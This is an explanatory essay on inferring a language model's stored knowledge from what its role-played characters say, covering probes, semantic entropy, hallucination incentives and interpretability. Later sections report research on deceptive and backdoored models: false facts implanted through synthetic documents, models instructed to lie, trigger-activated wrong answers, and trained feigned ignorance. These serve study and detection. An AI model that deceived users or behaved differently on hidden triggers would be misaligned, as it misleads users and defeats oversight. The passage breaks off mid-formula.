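# What a Language Model's Characters Say as Evidence of What the Model Knows

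## What it means for a network, and for a character, to know something

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on networks of this kind. Because one network can write as many different speakers, its replies are less reliable than they seem as evidence of what it knows. People who ask factual questions tend to read the replies as they would a person's, taking a right answer to show that the system has the information and "I don't know" to show that it lacks it. But a network asked to write as Charles Darwin may produce a naturalist who says he has never heard of DNA, and a minute later, in another conversation, it may explain the double helix. Darwin's answer is right for the character but is almost no evidence of what the network knows.

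We therefore need to distinguish the network from its characters. The network is the trained model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the computation that uses them. A character, or persona, is the speaker whose words the network is currently producing. Darwin is a character, and so is a tax expert in a made-up dialogue. The AI assistant is also a character, though this is less obvious.

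### From predicted text to an assistant

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer text. Because each draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. In computing the probabilities, the network also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. These depend on the text at hand, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers with access to the network can record or alter the activations.

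A base model is a network trained only to predict what comes next in a vast body of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, points out that this takes more than grammar. It gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to keep what David knows separate from what Linda knows. So even a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, can write a character who does not know something the text has already revealed.

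To create an assistant, developers format the text as a dialogue and have the network write one side. A base model can do this roughly if the prompt starts with enough sample conversations. Companies then add post-training, adjusting the weights on many such dialogues to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. Whoever deploys the assistant usually also adds a system prompt, a passage at the start of the conversation that describes who the assistant is and how it should behave. Users normally do not see it.

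On this description, the assistant is a part in a script. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) based their account of chatbots on this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argued that the network continues the dialogue with whatever a person who fits the description would plausibly say. They added that, unlike an actor who studies a definite role beforehand, the network maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and this range narrows as the conversation goes on. Their paper dealt with base models. They thought it unclear how well the account would apply after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and said that fine-tuning might blur the line between the network and its characters.

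Marks and his co-authors propose a persona selection model, in which a network learns during pre-training to simulate a large cast of characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from slips, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This makes sense if the network builds the Assistant partly from human speakers. Other evidence comes from activations. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 27B, told to act as a judge, introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that emulates a judge. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the pattern typical of the Assistant, the same weights produced a different character, who said "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

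Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. One of their experiments is evidence against a clean separation between the network and the character. They wrote a message in which a human promises the assistant a pleasant task (a sum about dice) if a coin lands heads and a vile one (a script for poisoning a city's water) if it lands tails, and they ended the text just after "it came up". The next word belongs to the human's message, so the assistant's preferences should not affect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the text, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently changed how the network continues text outside the assistant's turn too, so an examiner cannot assume that such text shows the network in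 a neutral state.

### Three ways for a network to have a fact

Information is "encoded" if the network contains it, regardless of which character is speaking. Researchers test for this in three ways, which sometimes give different results.

One way to tell whether a network holds a fact is to look for a prompt that brings it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to a crucial name, such as the club where Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as encoded if most of the model's gradable answers were right, either in completing the passage or in answering a question placed after it. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four questions asked without the passage, two of which ran backwards (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5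 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning before the answer. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not produce directly.

Those figures show that when large recent models fail to answer questions about facts of this kind correctly, they much more often have the fact stored but fail to access it than lack it altogether. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. Elicitation is the search for a method that gets a model to state what it does not state by default. If that search finds nothing, the model may still know the fact, because the search may have stopped too early.

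Researchers can also look for a network's knowledge in its activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right. (A truth probe does the same for true and false statements in general.) They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared among the 1,000, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it.

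In their worked example, Gekhman and colleagues ask which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" highest. This is recognition, which is weaker than recall because someone has to supply the right answer before the probe can pick it. Calderon and colleagues suspect that models would state much of this hidden knowledge if prompted better, in which case the two methods are finding the same thing. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of seven to nine billion parameters, so the size of the gap in today's largest systems is unknown.

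A task-performance test checks whether a model uses a fact when doing a task, rather than asking it for the fact or examining its activations. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Without asking for the temperature, they then gave the model tasks in which it matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

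Their experiments also show how much the three tests' results can differ. When the false fact came from a persuasive system prompt, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged, and its activations still distinguished the claim from things it had learned in ordinary training. Training on invented documents implanted facts more deeply, but not completely. A model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

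Whether the model knows something therefore depends on which test we mean. A student who wants facts from a chatbot cares about recall, while someone who suspects a model of hiding its abilities should care more about the oven code.

### Made up, out of date, or in character

A person who says something false may be mistaken, lying, or making it up. Shanahan and colleagues argue that ordinary talk of belief and intention doesn't literally apply to a chatbot, but that each of these cases has a counterpart in role-play.

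"Role play with large language models" distinguishes three ways a model's character can come to say something false. The first is invention, which the paper regards as the natural mode of an untuned model. When the text calls for an answer, the network produces something that sounds like one. If the invented detail is specific and stated confidently, this is usually called confabulation. The second is a falsehood said in good faith. If a network's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, the assistant it plays may say that the world champions are France, who won in 2018. The assistant is playing a helpful and truthful person, but the information in the network's weights is out of date. The third is deliberate deception, and the paper's example is a base model prompted to play a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows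 its age but not its mileage. A competent crook lies to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, because those are the facts they can't check.

The three kinds of false answer leave different traces. In repeated sampling, an examiner regenerates an answer many times from exactly the same context. Invented answers should then vary in meaning, and semantic entropy measures how much. The outdated answer should be France nearly every time. The dealer's lie may be just as consistent, because the situation calls for the same lie on every run. To expose it, the examiner changes the context by playing the first buyer in one conversation and the second in another, then compares the answers.

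A game of twenty questions shows why regenerating a reply can be informative. A user asks the assistant to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object, such as a violin, and answer accordingly. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the network doesn't pick one. It generates each answer to fit the previous ones, and when the user gives up and asks for the object, it names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the network will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

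Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) later applied this argument in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They had models host Hangman, and after four turns they split the conversation into parallel copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they proposed a different word that fitted the visible letters and asked whether it was the secret. A host with a real secret would confirm its own word and reject the rest. Four open models did this in only 2–12% of games. This result follows almost from logic alone. If two words fit everything on the page, and the network has only the page to go on, its reply has the same probabilities whichever word is supposed to be the secret. When the researchers kept the models' hidden reasoning from turn to turn, which ordinary chat interfaces don't do, success rose to 82–98%. The weights were the same, but the hidden text now gave the character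 a secret word.

A steady answer is harder to interpret than a scattered one. Scatter is good evidence that nothing fixes the answer, while stability shows that something does, which may be a stored fact, a role, or a quirk of the model. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a number from one to ten, then asked in separate conversations whether it was one, whether it was two, and so on. If a model had chosen a number, its ten probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1. For eleven of the seventeen models the total was below 0.05, because they answered no to nearly everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, but mostly because of a bias toward seven. At a setting that makes the sampler stick to the likeliest words, it answered yes to seven about 90% of the time. Someone who saw only that stability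 might wrongly conclude that the model had chosen a number.

Even a stable, plainly false statement doesn't show whose error it is. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Regenerating the line would give 50 in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside that character, for example from having another character by the same author cook an egg.

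### How much a statement should move the odds

All of this fits into one rule, which is Bayes' theorem in the form that uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | encoded, role) / P(statement | not encoded, role)

The odds are the probability that the network encodes the fact divided by the probability that it does not. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that this character would make the statement in this conversation if the network encodes the fact, divided by the same probability if it does not. A ratio far above 1 is evidence that the network encodes the fact, a ratio far below 1 is evidence that it does not, and a ratio near 1 means the statement is little or no evidence either way, however sincere it sounds. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

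| Statement | If encoded | If not encoded | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct detail that nobody could guess | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 900 to 1 (99.9%) |
| Darwin denies having heard of DNA | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 to 1 (49%) |
| An assistant trained to admit ignorance says "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 1 to 7 (12.5%) |

If a character gives a correct, unguessable detail, someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that the network had the fact should raise that to about 90%. Which character gives the detail hardly matters, because no role makes it easy to produce without the information. It does matter that the detail had not already appeared in the conversation and that the examiner can check it.

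Darwin's denial is very weak evidence. An examiner who began 99% sure that the network encodes DNA ends at just under 99%. Repeated denials add up only if 0.95 is the chance of staying in role on each separate run. In that case, a hundred denials in a hundred regenerations would multiply the ratio by itself a hundred times and take even odds down to about 1 to 62, which would be a serious case for ignorance. If 0.95 instead expresses doubt about whether this network can hold the role at all, the first denial settles most of that doubt and the other ninety-nine add almost nothing. On either reading, one run in which Darwin reveals how the bases pair would outweigh all hundred denials.

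The assistant's "I don't know" is evidence, but only because of the training that the 0.1 stands for, and developers can destroy its value by rewarding feigned ignorance, a character's denial of something the network has encoded. Marks and colleagues discuss an assistant ordered to keep its system prompt secret, which might learn to answer requests for the contents with either "I don't know" or "I can't say". They recommend the second, because the first is untrue and, on their account, rewarding it would shape a character more willing to lie. Feigned ignorance also pushes the 0.1 up towards 0.7, and at 0.7 the ratio is 1 and "I don't know" no longer gives the listener any evidence about what the network knows.

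Putting Darwin's question to the assistant gives a better likelihood ratio. The Darwin character would deny knowing about DNA whether or not the network had that knowledge, while the assistant would probably deny it only if the network lacked it.

### If the network has no voice of its own

The role-play account raises an objection to this whole line of inquiry. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no "true authentic voice", and that with a chatbot it is role-play all the way down. On their view, characters can appear to have beliefs, but the system that simulates them has none. If so, the network has no beliefs of its own for us to ask about when it plays Darwin.

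Part of the role-play account seems right and useful. On this account, the network plays both the assistant and Darwin, and the assistant is no more the network's sincere voice than Darwin is. The assistant's statements about DNA may have a better likelihood ratio than Darwin's, but that is because of how developers trained the assistant character, and on other subjects the ratio can be worse.

Philosophers who do find beliefs here tend to place them outside the network. In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters have minds in the sense that one cannot efficiently predict a conversation without crediting them with beliefs and desires. They add that the user and the network produce a character together, so its mind is not inside the network. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves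 open whether they are real beliefs, and attributes them to an entity that belongs to one thread of conversation. If either view is correct, a simulated Darwin can hold beliefs about heredity, including false ones, but these beliefs belong to the character and do not settle what the weights contain.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a blunter version of the objection, that language models are too inconsistent for talk of belief to be useful. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen different questions about each case, asking for probabilities, decisions or bets. They inferred a single number from some of the answers, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the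 others. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so something in these models is steady enough to be worth asking about. Weaker models did much worse.

The sixteen prompts varied the kind of question but not the speaker, so they don't show whether it belongs to the network or to the assistant. Some of it did not exist before the conversation. In a further experiment on two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written.

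The tests don't depend on the network having beliefs, so they still have results even if the objection is correct and nothing in the network deserves to be called belief. Either some prompt brings out the Boardwalk or none does, a probe ranks Volvo above or below BMW, and the oven code contains 350 or 450. Shanahan and colleagues also rely on the idea that a network can encode information, since they describe a falsehood told "in good faith" as one where the model has "incorrect information encoded in its weights". Networks trained before and after the 2022 final differ in the information they encode, whichever character is speaking.

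The objection does remove the hope that the right instruction will get an answer from the network itself rather than from a character. Slocum and colleagues tried such an instruction, telling models to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Models that had the false fact only from a system prompt stopped asserting it much more often than before, while most of those that had learned it from training on invented documents kept asserting it. Each reply still came from a character responding to a prompt, so it needs weighing like any other. Measurements of activations do not depend on an instruction to be sincere. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting a model into a role changes what it says but changes little in how it represents truth internally. That result is hard to state without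 distinguishing the network from the character.

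## Experts who give invented references and details

When a user asks a language model to answer as a cardiologist or a tax lawyer, the model has to write what someone with that expertise would say. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a short hospital guideline on acute heart failure. The model gave generic advice without a role, but as a cardiologist it gave more expert advice and added a reference that the researchers marked as fabricated. Some of the expert's details draw on encoded knowledge and others are confabulations, and a reader can't tell which are which because both come in the same confident tone.

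### Why an expert has an answer for everything

Medical guidelines, legal opinions and review articles are full of dates, doses and names of studies. A network writing in their style will eventually produce a phrase such as "a trial published in", which needs a year after it. The network may put nearly all of its probability on years since 1990, but no more than a few per cent on any one of them. The sampling program still picks one, and the finished sentence looks the same as if the network had put 99% on the correct year.

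"I don't know" is a possible but unlikely continuation in this kind of text. An author who doesn't know a figure usually leaves it out, so the training data contains few passages in which an expert starts a precise claim and then admits not knowing the number.

In *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, Van Buren (2023), an early enthusiast for expert roles, asked ChatGPT about "double slit time diffraction", a physics topic too recent for its training data. ChatGPT replied that the term was not widely recognised and that it could not explain it precisely. In another conversation, Van Buren supplied the title of a new paper on the subject and set a scene in which Richard Feynman and Emmy Noether discuss it at a whiteboard. The Feynman character immediately started writing equations, and Van Buren, speaking as Noether, had to point out that one was wrong. After several more prompts,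 the dialogue arrived at a formula that, by Van Buren's account, reproduced the paper's results.

The scene gave the model the central idea, an opening line and a series of expert hints that the plain question lacked, so the comparison was not controlled. The model stated the wrong equation as confidently as the right one. The network can't have encoded the paper, so its Feynman must have worked from general physics that it did encode. A specific, confident answer can therefore be derived, as well as remembered or invented.

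Requests for references have a similar effect. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models questions about four academic fields, with and without a request for references. When asked for references, the models gave almost 70,000, many of which matched no real publication. An automatic parser found none in the 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for them. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. But the parser searched only for formal references, so it would have missed a vague claim such as "studies show that 40% of patients". Experts make many such claims. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 answers in which one model, playing a role, had given unsupported specifics. The most common kind was a statistic (33%), followed by a named person, institution or other entity (25%).

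### Training that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that much of this behaviour comes from ordinary statistics and bad incentives. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can learn one only from a text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts of this kind, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that when many things appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. A network that has learned to write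 birthdays in general will also write them for people whose birthdays were missing from its training data.

The theorem assumes that the base model is calibrated, meaning roughly that claims it gives a 30% probability are true 30% of the time. The theorem does not imply that an assistant must invent things, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never do so.

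Post-training could teach a model to do something closer to that, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess even at a birthday, where *p* may be 1/365. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

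Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering and does better to abstain.

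Human ratings of answers add to the pressure to invent details. Developers often train assistants on these ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible invention can then get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance.

These arguments about incentives don't measure how much invention each incentive causes. But there is good evidence that a model's readiness to guess can vary independently of what it knows. *KGHaluBench* (2026) is a test built on a database of facts. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the entities in the test correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30% of the entities and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer much more often.

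### How often models make things up in 2026

The same separation appears in the strongest current models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, runs a benchmark of hard factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. To measure what a model does when it doesn't have the answer, the company calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes the original benchmark, reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%.

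Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but its net score (correct minus incorrect) is only 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, or about 69% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong.

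The share of a model's definite answers that are wrong is a useful guide to how far to trust a confident detail. Leaving partial answers aside, that share is about one in four for Fable and one in fourteen for Carbon. Fable gives more correct answers in total, but a definite answer from Fable is weaker evidence that the network contains the fact than one from Carbon.

Rates for scholarly references are harder to state because they depend on how closely a reference must match a real publication. In Naser's audit, which covered mostly small, cheap models without web search, the share of references with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A looser matching rule reduced the range to 9.3–23.8%. Over half of the references that failed the strict rule were close to a real publication, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Most failures were therefore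 distortions of something the network had partly encoded. The failure rate was also higher where the training data is probably thinner, at 50% in structural engineering compared with 27% in artificial intelligence and language processing.

Some of these references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references matched nothing even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors and gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase above that earlier level. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This estimate covers only the invented references that the human authors missed, so we can infer little from it about how often models invent references.

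### What the expert role changes

None of these figures compares a model in an expert role with the same model without the role. Researchers have made that comparison many times since 2023, and expert roles have helped with factual questions less than researchers first hoped. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles in a 2024 study and found no reliable benefit.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that giving models an expert role reduced their accuracy. They tested six models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with expert descriptions of different lengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small Mistral model was asked for the probability of rolling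 a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. As a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the network still had the knowledge behind those five points of accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role description engages the model's training in following instructions and that this interferes with recall, but they did not test the mechanism. The experts did better at tasks that depend on format and tone, such as writing a professional email.

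A larger set of open-ended questions gave a milder result. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in fields from cardiology to corporate law, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5. A simple instruction to be an expert left the accuracy score at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82, and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Since the grader was also a language model, it may have rated some plausible inventions as accurate.

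Ji and colleagues tested invention most directly. They took tasks from real users' conversations and gave each one to eight models, with and without the role that the user had assigned. A model then checked the answers for statistics, names, quotations and references that nothing in the conversation supported. Six of the eight models did worse in the role, but by at most 2.5 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, so experts seem to invent more mainly because they say more. Nobody looked the details up, so some of the "unsupported" ones may be true.

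The evidence suggests that an expert role changes how the network uses its knowledge but not the knowledge itself. The role can still change the substance of an answer as well as its manner. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding the words "as a data scientist" turned a generic answer into one that dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that giving fluids aggressively can be dangerous after a brain injury. The added words contain none of that information, so the network must have encoded it already, and the plain request had failed to bring it out. An expert role can therefore draw out real knowledge and lead to invented details in the same answer.

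### Asking the same question ten times

In 2023 Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales built SelfCheckGPT, a detector that looks for inconsistencies like DeepSeek's three birthdays. It has the model write a passage several more times, then compares each sentence of the original with the new versions. If every version of a biography says that a politician studied law but each gives a different year of birth, the law degree is probably correct and the year is suspect. The method needs only text, so it works on commercial systems that don't reveal their probabilities or activations.

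Comparing texts raises a difficulty, which is that a model can express one fact in many ways. In *Nature* in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by measuring variation in meaning. Their method, semantic entropy, works as follows:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question in the same context.
2. Have a language model compare the answers in pairs, and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" belong together, while "Paris" and "Lyon" do not.
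3. Estimate the probability *p(c)* of each cluster *c*. The simplest estimate is its share of the answers.
4. Calculate SE = −Σ *p(c)* log *p(c)*, adding over all the clusters.

Suppose that an expert character names the year of a clinical trial ten times. If all ten answers give the same year, there is one cluster with probability 1, and since log 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If four answers give one year, three another, two a third and one a fourth, the entropy is

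−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten different years would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten wordings of the same year would also give 2.30 if we compared the raw strings, but 0 if we grouped them by meaning.

Researchers usually judge such detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. That is useful for flagging answers to check, but when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right one still has the higher entropy about a fifth of the time.

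Naser's audit includes a cruder version of the same test for references. Each model answered every request three times. References that a model gave only once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Two extra runs were therefore enough to separate references whose odds of being real differed twentyfold. Agreement between models worked about as well. Titles that only one of the ten models produced matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models produced.

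Later work has mostly tried to avoid the extra computation that sampling requires. In 2024 Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used a simpler measure, the average log probability the network assigned to the tokens of its answer. In six models of one to eight billion parameters, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. The models and questions differed from Farquhar's, so these figures don't show which method is better. Average token probability also falls when the network spreads probability over different wordings of the same answer, which doesn't raise semantic entropy.

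### Unsteady knowledge and steady falsehoods

A network's answers can vary even on questions it is able to answer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, repeats easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models each got 99.3–100% of the questions right at least once. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got just over 92% right every time. So it could answer nearly all of the questions that it didn't get right every time.

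How a model answers can matter as much as what information it has stored. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, reliably counts one D. Similarly, the models in experiments by Calderon and colleagues often produced a fact only after reasoning or when they saw its original context. High semantic entropy therefore shows that the model did not settle on an answer to this question when asked in this way, but it is weaker evidence that the network lacks the fact.

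Low entropy can also mislead, by making a false answer look true. If the training data repeats a popular misconception often enough, the network learns it just as it learns a truth, and all ten answers will agree. The same could happen with invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A network later trained on enough papers citing the same nonexistent article could give that reference every time, and repeated sampling would then make it look real.

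A model playing a role can also give the same false answer each time, as with the crooked car dealer, so it helps to ask the model about its answer instead of repeating the question. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instructed models to give false answers, then had them rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. The models often rated their defence much higher than the likelihood. They still gave low estimates of likelihood when the researchers showed them their own answers in a fresh conversation, without the instruction to deceive. At best, these estimates separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.99 when the prompt had asked for falsehoods, and 0.89 when it had not.

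Human readers don't have this help. When shown pairs of deceptive answers, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the answer rated more defensible.

Falsehoods that come from training are harder to catch. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, had learned from invented documents that cakes bake at 450°F. Asad and colleagues examined models that earlier researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be correct. An answer can therefore be false even if it has low entropy and a high confidence rating, and someone has to look the fact up or ask again without the trigger to find out.

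## Questions about people who do not exist

Assistants sometimes admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. When they removed the dialogue format and had the same network complete the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball".

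The apology is evidence about the network only if it depends on what the network has stored, and is not just a polite response that post-training taught the model to give to every hard question.

### Predicting which questions a model can answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper from before ChatGPT's release, studied whether models can tell what they know. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly base models. In one experiment, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "True", called P(True), was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and larger models did better.

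Another measure, P(IK), for "I know", uses the question without a proposed answer. The researchers added a small extra output to the network and trained it to predict what share of the model's sampled answers would be right. If 30 of 100 samples were right, the target was 0.3. After training on trivia, this output could partly pick out the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those new tasks.

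A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly capable models with different training data, and found that each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) repeated the comparison with three newer models, training one classifier on a model's own activations and another on a different model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics they gave none. Models therefore carry some information about their own gaps, but much of what these classifiers detect is general difficulty.

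### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the computation that produces the apology. They broke the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns of activity that each tend to accompany one recognisable thing, such as sports or a first name. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", was active when the assistant said it lacked information or questioned the premise of a request.

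The dialogue format activates the "can't answer" features, so the assistant tends by default to decline whatever the user asks. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to activate by default whenever a name appears. A name like Michael Jordan activates features labelled "known entity" and "known answer", which suppress the tendency to decline, and the sports features can then determine the reply. On this account, the network declines a question about Batkin because nothing about the name suppresses the default, so it doesn't have to search for the name and find nothing.

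The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the assistant named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan question, the assistant sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the assistant decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

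The random sports are good evidence that the original denial was honest. If the network had stored Batkin's sport and the assistant had been withholding it, removing the refusal should usually have produced the right answer. Instead it produced a guess, much like the pickleball answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because such a strong intervention could also disrupt recall of a stored fact.

### How researchers found the features

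This work built on a study of smaller open models, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking activations into features. The activations at one point in the network form a long list of numbers, **x**. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of directions:

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

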